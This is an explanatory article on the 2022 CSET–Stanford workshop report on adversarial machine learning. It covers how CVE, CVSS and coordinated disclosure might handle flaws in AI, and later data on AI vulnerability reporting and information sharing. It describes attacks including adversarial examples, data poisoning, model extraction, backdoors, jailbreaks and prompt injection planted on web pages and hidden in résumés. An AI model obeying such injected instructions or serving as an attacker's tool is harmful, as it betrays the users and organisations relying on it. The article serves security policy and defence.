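# The 2022 CSET–Stanford workshop on adversarial machine learning and cybersecurity

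## The workshop, its participants and its report

In July 2022 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance at Stanford's Cyber Policy Center held a workshop on adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on machine learning systems and of defences against them. The hosts wanted to know whether security flaws in AI are enough like flaws in ordinary software for the same people and procedures to deal with both. Nine months later, Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023) reported in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* that they largely are, provided that security teams acquire some new expertise and adapt their procedures.

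Software companies have spent decades developing ways to receive reports of flaws, assign them identifiers, rate their severity and fix them. AI developers had no comparable routine in 2022, although researchers had been fooling image and voice recognition systems for years and organisations were adopting machine learning for decisions about credit, jobs and health care. The workshop therefore also discussed whether companies could defend their models, who is liable when an attack succeeds, and how governments could help.

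Musser and colleagues distinguished the AI model, which is only the parameters produced by training, from the AI system, which also includes the software, sensors, rules and hardware around the model. They took their definition of a vulnerability from ordinary security practice: a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a security policy, written or unwritten. The cause can be a programming mistake, a poor design decision, or an unlucky interaction between two parts that each work as intended. An AI vulnerability is a vulnerability in any part of an AI system. This definition partly answers the workshop's question in advance, because it is broad enough to count a misled image classifier as a security flaw.

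### Who took part

Micah Musser, a research analyst at CSET, and Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow there, organised the workshop with James X. Dempsey of the Stanford programme, Jonathan Spring and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar. Spring was then an analyst in the CERT Division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which has long experience of handling software flaws. By the time the report came out, he had moved to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian US government agency. Siva Kumar worked in security research at Microsoft, where his job title was "data cowboy".

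The workshop brought together academics, lawyers, officials, industry security specialists and red-teamers, who attack AI systems to test them. Daniel Rohrer headed software product security at NVIDIA. Christina Liaghati and Mikel Rodriguez came from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government; Rodriguez directed its AI and Autonomy Innovation Center and later went to DeepMind. Jonathan Elliott was chief of test and evaluation at the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, and Rumman Chowdhury led Twitter's team on machine learning ethics and accountability. Three more participants joined the discussion but did not help write the report: Aalok Mehta, who led US public policy at OpenAI; Cristian Canton Ferrer of Meta's Responsible AI team; and Kendra Albert, a lawyer at Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic. The participants from industry had inside knowledge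 of deployed systems, but they also had an interest in favoring familiar procedures over new regulation.

### The attacks they had in mind

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model get it wrong. An image classifier gives every possible label for a picture a score. An attacker who knows the model can calculate which small changes to the picture raise a wrong label's score fastest, and keep making them until that label scores highest. The changes can be too slight for a person to notice, but they don't have to be. Musser and colleagues cited a 2018 experiment in which researchers put a few pieces of tape on a stop sign, and a vision model of the kind a self-driving car might use classified it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign.

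Data poisoning happens earlier, while the model is still learning. The attacker tampers with the training data so that the model misbehaves. The best-known case is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations with people on Twitter. In 2016, users sent it abusive messages, it began producing abuse itself, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day.

Other attackers try to extract information from a model. In model extraction, an outsider sends a model many inputs, records the outputs and trains a copy on the results. Researchers found that the spam filter in Proofpoint's email security product was vulnerable to this. A spammer with a good copy of the filter can test messages on it privately and send only those that get through. Attackers can also extract private data by exploiting the information that a model retains from its training. Models often make more confident predictions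 about records they were trained on. If a clinic trains a model on the records of its diabetes patients, an outsider who already has some of a neighbour's details may be able to tell from the model's outputs whether the neighbour's record was among them, and so learn that the neighbour has diabetes.

### An ordinary software flaw, from discovery to patch

The workshop proposed handling such attacks through the routine that already exists for ordinary software. In an invented example of that routine, a student finds that the login page of a home router, made by a small firm called Larch, crashes when she enters a password several thousand characters long. After a weekend's work, she has a password that gives her control of the router.

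She could publish at once, but then burglars would know of the flaw before owners could act. She could also keep quiet, but someone less scrupulous might find it next. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is a compromise in which she tells Larch first and the public later, usually once a fix exists. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the work into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon, can also step in when a finder and a vendor fail to reach each other, or when one flaw affects many vendors. It has coordinated disclosures since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*.

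Larch's engineers reproduce the crash, decide how urgent it is relative to their other reports, and start on a fix. Meanwhile, the flaw needs an identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme. The programme gives each publicly disclosed flaw a unique one, consisting of the letters CVE, a year and a serial number, so that the student, Larch and the makers of security scanners know they are discussing the same flaw. Several hundred organisations, many of them vendors, have authority to assign these identifiers. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require that the authority whose remit best fits the product, often the vendor itself, get the first opportunity to assign one. Larch is too small to be an authority, so it applies to MITRE, an authority of last resort that also accepts an application from the finder if the vendor refuses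 to apply. Once the flaw is public, the authority has 72 hours to publish a record that identifies at least one affected product and the type or cause of the flaw.

The name doesn't indicate how bad the flaw is. Security teams rate severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a score from 0 to 10. Its base score depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw, how hard the attack is, whether it needs a password or a victim's help, and how much damage it does. Anyone on the internet can reach Larch's login page, and an attacker needs no password or help to gain complete control. CVSS version 3.1 gives the flaw 5.9 points for damage and 3.9 for ease of attack, a total of 9.8. If attackers could reach the page only from the home's own network, the score would be 8.8. *Vulnerability Metrics*, a guide from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), rates scores from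 7.0 to 8.9 "high" and those from 9.0 "critical", so the flaw's rating would drop from critical to high.

A base score measures how severe a flaw could be. It does not account for whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or how much a particular owner has at stake. The scoring system has other metrics for both, but NVD does not supply them. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, therefore advised security teams to also consider evidence of exploitation, exposure and business impact when setting priorities.

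Larch releases its patch and, on the same day, an advisory with the CVE identifier and the score. Routers stay vulnerable until their owners install the patch, and some owners never will. Installing the patch or discarding the router is remediation, which removes the flaw. An owner who only blocks access to the login page from the internet has mitigated the flaw, which makes an attack less likely or less harmful but leaves the faulty code in place. Musser and colleagues observed that machine learning engineers do not generally draw this distinction. It matters in their field because retraining a model to remove a flaw can be expensive or impossible, so mitigation may be the only option.

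The CVE programme, which would have to handle flaws in AI as well, is under much more strain today than in 2022. O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, recalled that it kept its US government funding in 2025 only through a last-minute reprieve, and described a new CISA plan to improve its governance and the accuracy of its records. The main pressure is the rising number of identifiers. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, cited one tracker's count of 97,664 for 2026 by the morning of 14 November, against 48,150 in the whole of 2025. According to the security firm VulnCheck, most of the growth comes from people using AI to search ordinary code for flaws, and attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of the total.

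### Whether the danger was real

In 2022, most of the evidence that AI systems were open to attack came from academic experiments, and public records of real attacks were scarce. In *Addressing the Security Risks of AI*, published in the online magazine Lawfare on 11 April 2023, Dempsey (2023) recalled asking the participants whether anyone questioned that AI in actual use was vulnerable to malicious compromise, or whether the concern was merely theoretical. He wrote that the participants from industry and government agreed "uniformly" that the problem was real. Some added that digital systems have so many other weaknesses that attackers did not yet need to target the AI. All of them expected attacks to become more frequent as AI spread. According to the report, they guessed that this would happen wherever defeating a model would make money for a criminal or give a state a strategic advantage.

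This is an organiser's recollection, and he named no incident. The people who answered had also chosen to work in AI security. But several of them were discussing their own employers' products, which gave them little reason to exaggerate. Dempsey described the group as "a cautious crew" that did not want to raise false alarms.

OpenAI released ChatGPT, the product that would change the subject most, in November 2022, four months after the workshop, and the report mentions it only in an endnote. Musser and colleagues noted there that users had quickly begun working together on prompts that made the model ignore its safety guidelines, a practice soon called "jailbreaking". They took it as a sign that real attacks might look less sophisticated than the ones researchers study. The report does not mention prompt injection, in which text placed in a language model's input makes it follow an attacker's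 instructions. The participants were thinking mainly of models that sort, recognise and recommend, and their advice dates from before most people had used a model that takes instructions.

### The eleven recommendations

CSET published the report in April 2023; Stanford's Cyber Policy Center dates it to 4 April. Dempsey's article followed a week later, and the Lawfare Podcast episode *Jim Dempsey and Jonathan Spring on Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* explained the argument. On 27 April the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced three paragraphs of Dempsey's article in his blog post *Security Risks of AI*.

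The recommendations fall under four topics. "High-risk" in 2.3 refers to systems that automate or influence socially sensitive decisions, such as who gets a loan, a home or medical treatment.

| Topic | No. | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Extending traditional cybersecurity to AI vulnerabilities | 1.1 | Organisations that build or deploy AI models should use a risk management framework that covers security throughout the system's life cycle. |
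| | 1.2 | Researchers, security practitioners and AI organisations should experiment with extending existing cybersecurity processes to AI vulnerabilities. |
| | 1.3 | Adversarial machine learning specialists should consult those who work on AI bias and robustness, and other relevant communities. |
| Information sharing and security mindsets | 2.1 | Organisations that deploy AI should pursue arrangements for sharing information about threats. |
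| | 2.2 | Deployers should build a culture of security into every stage of AI development. |
| | 2.3 | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems must prioritise transparency. |
| Legal status of AI vulnerabilities | 3.1 | US agencies with authority over cybersecurity should clarify how AI security fits into their regulation. |
| | 3.2 | Anti-hacking laws need no amendment at this time to deal with attacks on AI. |
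| Research to improve AI security | 4.1 | Adversarial machine learning researchers and cybersecurity practitioners should work together more closely. |
| | 4.2 | Public programmes for AI research should give security more weight, and fund open-source tools for it. |
| | 4.3 | Governments should go beyond writing standards and provide test beds or enable audits. |

Little of this requires new technology. CSET's one-page *Summary of Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* describes many of the difficulties as "social, not technical". Most of the recommendations are for organisations to change their habits, and only the last two call for government funding.

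A majority of the workshop's participants endorsed the recommendations, but Musser and colleagues gave no vote counts. The report has 17 authors, who warned that they hold a wide range of views and do not necessarily endorse every individual recommendation. They also did not write on behalf of their employers, so recommendation 3.2, for instance, is not Microsoft's or CISA's position on hacking law. Participants also agreed less on some points than the table suggests. On transparency, they widely supported a minimum, such as telling people when a high-risk system is assessing them, but disagreed about how much further to go. Many objected to telling the public about every flaw.

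## Handling AI flaws through existing disclosure processes

The workshop's central proposal was to handle AI flaws through the same process used for Larch's router. Musser and colleagues reported general agreement that CVE identifiers, CVSS scores and coordinated disclosure are probably broad enough for many types of AI vulnerability, although they were not designed for AI. Participants knew that AI flaws differ from software flaws, but did not think this justified separate processes. Recommendation 1.2 therefore calls for experimenting with extending the existing ones. Musser and colleagues warned companies not to give their security teams this work without extra training and resources.

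Recommendation 1.1 concerns risk management, which is how an organisation decides which risks to accept and which to reduce. For example, a bank that learns outsiders can manipulate its credit model has to decide whether to switch the model off or keep it running behind other safeguards, and how much accuracy to give up for security. Musser and colleagues wanted organisations to plan for such choices from the start of development, and to consider involving the people the model affects.

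Recommendation 1.3, on consulting people who study bias in AI, reflects several participants' view that AI vulnerabilities resemble bias more than they resemble software bugs in some important respects. Both can result from poor data or bad design choices, even without a programming mistake. Twitter had already applied a security practice to bias in 2021, when it held a contest for finding bias in one of its algorithms. The contest was modelled on bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reports of security flaws.

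### Earlier versions of the proposal

Three of the workshop's organisers had already published on the question. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) considered what would happen if machine learning flaws received CVE identifiers. Its example was a CERT/CC warning about gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, which adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to reduce its errors. An attacker can make classifiers trained this way give wrong answers of the attacker's choosing. The warning had no CVE identifier, but it seemed to qualify for one under the programme's written rules. Because nobody knew a secure way to use the method, a single identifier would have covered every system trained with it.

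Such an identifier would have caused problems. Nobody owns gradient descent, so no vendor was responsible for fixing it. CVSS scores are based on the reasonable worst case, which is very bad for an algorithm that anyone can put to any use. Spring and colleagues considered a case in which an attacker could reach the model over a network without a password and cause a car to crash. It scored 10.0, the maximum, compared with 9.8 for complete control of Larch's router. They suspected that the scoring system was at fault. The flaw also had no fix, but many organisations have policies that require them to promptly fix every flaw with a CVE identifier.

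Some CERT/CC analysts thought the warning described a type of weakness rather than a particular flaw. MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogues such types and already had an entry for adversarial inputs. According to Cisco, a working group has since revised that entry and added one for software that fails to check AI-generated output.

Spring and colleagues then considered giving CVE identifiers to individual trained models. Other researchers had designed a T-shirt pattern that hid its wearer from two popular person detectors. A CVE record for those detectors could include practical advice, such as switching to infrared cameras, because a pattern that fools a heat sensor is much harder to make than a printed shirt. However, every trained model at the time was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, so every released model would have had an open CVE, and researchers might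 have stopped sharing their models. Spring and colleagues called the changes "simultaneously minor and revolutionary" and made no final recommendation.

In their working paper, *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, Dempsey and Grotto were more confident. Andrew Grotto directed the Stanford programme that later co-hosted the workshop. In *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the working paper, Dempsey (2021) reasoned that existing policies should already cover AI models because they are software. But if those policies never mention AI, many people will not realise that it is included. He and Grotto wanted the government to state explicitly that the policies cover AI, at least in the short run. For example, CISA could state that its order requiring federal agencies to accept vulnerability reports also applies to AI systems.

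Four months before the workshop, Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, put more emphasis on what would have to change. They expected fixes to be slow and partial, and responsibility to shift from vendors to users. Their main recommendation was to write disclosures for the people who run AI systems as well as for the companies that make them.

### How AI flaws differ from software flaws

Musser and colleagues listed four ways AI flaws differ from traditional software vulnerabilities. An AI flaw generally comes from the interaction of training data with the training algorithm, may be impossible to patch, and can vary between copies of a model. People may also disagree about whether it is a flaw.

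Because AI flaws originate in data, they are hard to predict and find. In conventional software, engineers can look for the line of code that fails to check the length of a password, but no such line makes a classifier misread a stop sign. The classifier's developers often cannot tell what weaknesses a dataset will produce until they have trained the model, and even then they cannot test every picture that someone might show it.

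AI flaws are hard to patch because there is no line of code to correct. Developers usually have to retrain the model, which can make it worse at its ordinary work. Lohn and Hoffman cited a competition to protect image classifiers against subtle alterations. The winning entry needed additional training on more than a billion images. Its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, and the alterations still fooled it more than half the time. These figures predate March 2022, so they explain the workshop's pessimism but do not measure today's defences. Retraining can also be too expensive. OpenAI found a bug in GPT-3, then its best-known language model, and decided it was not serious enough to justify retraining at an estimated cost of $4.6 million.

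Sometimes the best decision is not to apply a patch. Early research suggested that protecting a model against one attack can expose it more to another. For example, a defence that stops attackers from hiding a tank in an image may make it easier to insert one that isn't there. Musser and colleagues added that nobody has a satisfactory definition of a patch for a model. Developers can meet some of the formal definitions without fixing the flaw. Flaws in the rest of an AI system are often easier to fix, because filtering the inputs may be enough.

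Security teams normally look up their software's version number to find out whether they are at risk, but this is less reliable for AI models because copies of the same model can differ. Some companies retrain their models continually on new data, so a flaw may disappear before anyone has finished reporting it. Other models adapt to their users. If a phone's face recognition adjusts to its owner, an image that unlocks one phone may not unlock another, and a single patch may not work for both.

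Musser and colleagues used facial recognition to show that it can be hard to define a flaw. Someone who alters a photograph to defeat the system has made an adversarial example, but someone who wears sunglasses may get the same result, usually without meaning to. The CVE programme generally lets the owner of a product decide what is a vulnerability in it, which would settle some of these cases. This is less helpful when one company trained the underlying model, another adapted it and a third holds a patent on the algorithm.

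### Secrecy when there is no patch

Patching matters most for coordinated disclosure, in which the finder normally keeps a flaw secret until there is a fix. According to Musser and colleagues, the participants could not agree on what a finder should do when no patch is coming. One suggested more secrecy, since publishing an unpatched flaw makes attacks more likely. Another argued that the case for secrecy is weaker without a patch, because secrecy benefits society mainly by encouraging vendors to produce patches, and that users need an early warning to protect themselves.

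The argument for secrecy works only while attackers don't know about the flaw, and whole classes of attack are already public. Spring and colleagues cited a tracker that listed more than 1,900 papers on adversarial examples between 2014 and 2020. Secrecy may still protect people when someone finds a working method of defeating a particular product, but if it lasts until a patch arrives, it could last forever. Lohn and Hoffman noted that the British government does not disclose flaws in software it considers "vulnerable-by-design", reasoning that fixing one of many brings no security benefit. They warned that similar logic, applied to AI, could leave users of a great many systems unaware of their risks.

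The argument for early warning holds only if users can act on the warning. A phone's owner can turn off face recognition, and a guarded site can install infrared cameras. But a loan applicant can do nothing about a flaw in the bank's model, so warning the bank matters more than warning the public. Lohn and Hoffman also thought it fairly safe to publish working attacks on AI, because such attacks tended to fail outside the laboratory. For example, camouflage on a missile launcher is useless if the detector recognises the launcher in a single frame. Their view was reasonable for image classifiers, but jailbreaks for ChatGPT are ordinary text that anyone can copy.

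Both participants linked secrecy to patches, yet a vendor without a patch may still be able to reduce the risk. Proofpoint's spam filter, for example, gave outsiders the model's exact scores, which greatly reduced the number of messages they needed to build a copy (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024, *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*). Proofpoint responded by giving out less information. A vendor needs time to prepare such a mitigation, just as it needs time to write a patch. It makes sense to keep the flaw secret during that time, up to a fixed limit, and then tell users what can go wrong and how to reduce the risk. The finder can still withhold the working attack, or share it only with security teams that need it for testing.

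### What has reached the CVE list

By September 2022, the CVE process had hardly been used for flaws in machine learning models. Musser and colleagues knew of only one such entry, CVE-2019-20634, for the Proofpoint flaw, on a list that had held about 140,000 entries two years earlier. Spring and colleagues had mentioned another candidate, CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in Apple's Face ID that Apple fixed by improving its machine learning models.

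Later figures are larger, but they count different things. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025 into three groups. The system labelled about 1.05% (roughly 1,340) as "AI Supply Chain", meaning traditional flaws in the software and components behind AI products. It labelled about 0.52% (roughly 670) as "Adversarial AI", meaning threats of the kind in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The rest were "Non-AI". Disclosures in the adversarial group picked up from 2024, though some of NIST's attack types remained rare. The adversarial share is so small that a classifier that mislabelled one ordinary flaw in 200 as adversarial would produce about as many entries by mistake.

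An adversarial attack can also qualify for a CVE without any flaw in a model. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page on prompt injection lists CVE-2024-3303, in the software development platform GitLab. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private entry in a project's issue tracker. The record lists the affected and fixed versions, as it would for a router. The existing process works well here because GitLab is a product with an owner, version numbers and a patch.

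The CVE programme is under strain from flaws that AI finds in ordinary code, which are a separate matter from flaws in AI. More than 700 people registered for a forum on AI-enabled discovery that the CVE Program (2026) held on 30 July. Some participants said they were seeing ten times as many reports as before, many of them false or duplicates. In August Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported that GitHub alone had published more than 7,000 identifiers that year. For a six-month trial, the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* lets leading AI companies assign identifiers to flaws they discover. People must validate the findings, and a vendor with no numbering authority of its own has 72 hours to obtain an identifier elsewhere before the AI company can assign one.

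### Whether a model should have its own CVE

NVIDIA, in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, argued that a model is usually the wrong thing to add to the CVE list. A model is a file of numbers that other software loads and runs. If outsiders copy it by sending many queries, the application should have limited their access. If loading the file runs malicious code, the fault is in the file format or the loading software. NVIDIA compared the model to a database that works as designed when it answers a malicious query passed on by a poorly secured website. It also objected that any model with unrestricted access is open to extraction and adversarial inputs, so an identifier that only restates this gives a security team nothing to fix.

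NVIDIA allowed one exception, for models with backdoors. An attacker can poison the training data so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a secret trigger. The compromised file is a specific object that people can identify and stop using, and a CVE might help them do so. Even so, NVIDIA thought that checking where data and models come from would often deal with the problem better.

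Of the two early entries, Proofpoint's fits NVIDIA's view because the company's remedy was to change what its product revealed. Apple's remedy for Face ID was a better model, which shows that a model can have a particular flaw that its owner is able to fix. NVIDIA's argument is also weaker for models that anyone can download, because thousands of applications may use the same file and their makers would benefit from a common name for a defect in it. NVIDIA releases its own models, so it has an interest in keeping them off the list.

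The CVE programme has moved towards NVIDIA's position, though not easily. Its AI working group began in August 2024, according to *No CVE, No Problem*, an article by the security company Zafran. The group asked its members which cases should receive an identifier, and the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) for 22 January described the answers as "surprisingly mixed". The members were specialists who knew the rules well, so their disagreement is evidence that the existing definition does not settle which cases qualify. Zafran reported an early attempt to decide this for prompt injection. A prompt that only gets past a model's filters would generally not qualify, but one that exposes personal data could.

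By the autumn the group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 1 October record the group's view that most problems arise in the applications of models rather than in the models themselves. The draft focused on prompt injection and on flaws in how software loads model files. The board asked for precise guidance on how to distinguish a vulnerability from a weakness or an attack, a question that had divided CERT/CC's analysts five years earlier.

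### A separate process for flaws in models

Because of the differences, Cattell and colleagues proposed "coordinated flaw disclosure", which would borrow from the existing practice but replace its definition of a vulnerability. They define a flaw as any unexpected behaviour of a model outside the intent and scope of its design. This would cover bias and other harms that do not breach security.

One proposed process starts with a model card, a document that describes a model and its uses. The vendor would extend it to state what the whole system is for, how well it should perform and which known problems are out of scope. For example, the maker of a malware detector might promise to flag no more than one harmless file in a thousand. A single wrongly flagged file would then not show a flaw, since every such model makes mistakes, but a reliable way of getting malware past the detector would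 be worth reporting. Software would check whether the reported behaviour occurs. If the vendor still rejected the report, an independent panel would decide, and could examine the vendor's confidential data.

This gives a clear answer to the sunglasses problem, since the failure is a flaw only if the vendor promised that its system would recognise people in sunglasses. The weakness is that the vendor writes the promises, so a vendor that promises little has few flaws to answer for. Cattell and colleagues acknowledged that the French company Mistral had released a model for others to build on with a card too sparse for their process to work. The panel would also have to judge whether a hiring model is biased or a moderation system is unfair, and people disagree about those questions far more than about whether a router crashes.

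The scheme conflicts with the workshop's advice less than it first appears. The existing process can handle flaws like GitLab's, for which a CVE was enough, while a new process handles cases like a biased hiring model, which would not qualify for a CVE. This works as long as finders know where to send their reports.

### What AI companies accept

Any disclosure process depends on companies being willing to receive reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these companies, 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities of any kind, and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Among companies that make the underlying models, 8% had no channel and 48% mentioned AI. Among sellers of data science and machine learning platforms, 68% had no channel.

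Among the policies that do mention AI, coverage varies greatly by type of problem. Piao and colleagues counted how often companies declared each type in or out of scope.

| Type of problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
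| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by a model) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small but consistent. Companies readily accept reports of a stolen model or a breach of customers' data, which their security teams would recognise from ordinary software. They are much more reluctant to accept reports about a model's output. Google excluded jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session and a complete fix may be infeasible. OpenAI excluded some issues because it could not fix them directly. The workshop discussed the lack of a patch as a problem of timing, but companies now treat it as a reason to refuse reports altogether.

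Most companies that accept reports of AI flaws have done roughly what recommendation 1.2 proposed. Piao and colleagues found 33 bug bounty programmes with public rewards for AI flaws. Of these, 20 used the same price scale as for any other flaw, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. Some of the most active companies have also set up separate channels for problems that their ordinary programmes exclude. Google, for instance, has one for reports of abuse, which it describes as a risk often inherent in a product's features.

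## Sharing information about attacks and testing AI security

Disclosure processes deal with reported flaws, but they don't show how often attackers exploit them. In 2022 nobody knew how often this happened, and Musser and colleagues gave three reasons. Most of the evidence came from research and companies' own tests rather than from real attacks. Nobody systematically tracked which models and datasets organisations used, or what flaws these had, and the CVE list had only one entry for a machine learning flaw. Many security teams also knew too little about machine learning to recognise some attacks.

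Companies had little incentive to look for attacks on their AI systems. If someone fools a bank's fraud detector, the payment looks like any other approved payment. Several participants thought companies were reluctant to disclose flaws in AI because these attracted more attention than ordinary flaws. Musser and colleagues suspected that some organisations would rather not know about such problems.

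Musser and colleagues checked two public collections of AI attacks and incidents in September 2022. ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of ways to attack AI systems, had 15 case studies. Only one, the poisoning of the chatbot Tay, resembled a real attack of a type that researchers in the field study. Musser and colleagues thought ATLAS probably missed a great many attacks, because victims avoid publicity. The AI Incident Database, which relies on public reports, labelled four incidents as deliberate. One was clearly data poisoning, which affected image results for Jewish baby strollers. The others were the 2010 "flash crash" in share prices, a blockchain incident, and a deepfake that its makers published to warn about deepfakes.

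ATLAS now has 57 case studies, according to the training company EC-Council. That total depends partly on how much effort people put into writing up cases, so its growth does not measure the growth of attacks. MITRE (2023) reported that in one of the cases, an attack on a facial recognition system used by a foreign tax authority caused losses of more than $77 million.

### Attacks that researchers can count

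Prompt injection is easier to count than most attacks because researchers can find instructions planted on public web pages. Google's *AI threats in the wild*, published in April 2026, describes a search of Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Software first looked for typical phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. Most matches came from articles about prompt injection, so Google used its Gemini model to assess whether each passage was out of place on its page, and people checked the results.

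Many of the injections were pranks, attempts to make AI assistants promote a business, or attempts to keep AI away. One sent AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. A few tried to steal data or delete the user's files, but these were crude, and Google thought the file-deleting commands were unlikely to work. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no totals, so the rise may be from a very small number.

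For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases. After removing innocent matches, they had 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, about eight pages per million. Two other search services brought the total to 15,387 injections.

Only 13 of these were attempts to extract secrets. More than half were instructions to produce garbage, such as random numbers. About 4,100 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted text, and about 3,100 were meant to expose bots. Website operators had planted most of the injections on their own sites, often to defend their pages against automated copying. It is debatable whether this counts as an attack, just as it is debatable whether wearing sunglasses counts as an attack on facial recognition.

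Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injections. The models followed the injected instructions at most 8% of the time, and the highest rates came from smaller models reading plain text. When the page kept its structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. Both searches relied on known phrases, so they would miss injections with original wording.

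Prompt injections are much more common in job applications, where a successful one could help the applicant get a job. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 real résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ. Their detectors looked for text that software can extract from a file but a person cannot see, such as white letters on a white background. About 1% of the résumés contained hidden text meant to influence automated screening. The share jumped in 2024 and has since fallen slightly, but the number of such résumés keeps growing because people send more applications.

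More than 90% of the hidden passages listed skills or experience, which could also fool an ordinary keyword search, and contained no instructions. At most about 200 résumés tried to give a model instructions. hireEZ uses the detectors in its own products, so it has an interest in the problem, but the results fit the participants' guess that attacks would appear wherever someone could profit.

### Sharing what companies see

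Someone who copies a bank's credit model by sending it thousands of queries leaves traces only in that bank's records. Other banks will not learn of the attack unless that bank tells them, and Musser and colleagues found that this rarely happened. Participants from industry and government said that they would benefit from regular exchanges, but that bureaucracy, policy and culture hindered these. Recommendation 2.1 is therefore that organisations that deploy AI arrange to share information with others they trust, through anything from regular informal meetings to a new formal organisation.

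The closest match is the AI Incident Sharing initiative, which MITRE launched in October 2024 after working with more than 15 companies (MITRE, 2024). Anyone can submit an incident, and trusted contributors receive anonymised data about it. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024), the part of MITRE that built the system, compared the system's role to that of the CVE programme. The system records useful details, such as which model or data the attack affected, who the attacker was and how the victim noticed, in a format based on one that security teams already use for other threats. In IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative* (2024), Christina Liaghati of MITRE, a co-author of the workshop report, presented the initiative as an answer to the shortage of real-world data.

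It is hard to tell how much companies share through it. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, reported more than 45 new attack techniques and sub-techniques, more than 20 new case studies and a faster way of analysing major incidents, but did not say how many incidents had been submitted.

CISA offers another channel through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with industry and other governments. After holding two exercises on AI security incidents with companies, US agencies and international partners, it published a playbook in January 2025 for sharing information about AI security through the collaborative (CISA, 2025). CISA analyses what it receives and passes it on to partners, according to GovFresh's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. Participation is voluntary. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing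 Act of 2015 gives legal protection to companies that take part, but it expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it.

The US government has also planned an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI. ISACs let organisations in one industry exchange warnings about threats. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC in July 2025. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the Department of Homeland Security, a White House cyber office and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) were assigned to create it. In February 2026 a senior CISA official described the project as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The centre does not appear to have opened since. A separate organisation was already using the name AI-ISAC in 2024, when its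 director appeared on the podcast Redefining CyberSecurity.

IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's centre, objected to the plan and argued for using existing centres in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. IT-ISAC would naturally prefer not to have a rival, but its argument is close to the workshop's case against separate processes for AI. A bank's security team already knows its counterparts in the banking centre, and an attack on one bank's credit model matters most to other banks.

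Official attention has since moved towards reporting to the government. Slides for NIST's May workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), define information sharing as a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, and incident reporting as a formal notice to a designated authority. On 12 November, a White House task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears Sunset* (2026). The discussion concerned attacks carried out with AI, which are not necessarily attacks on AI, and the task force adopted no rule.

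Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* that CISA has been absent from public discussions of the task force. Experts told him that the task force could have trouble working with critical infrastructure operators without the agency.

### Security from the start

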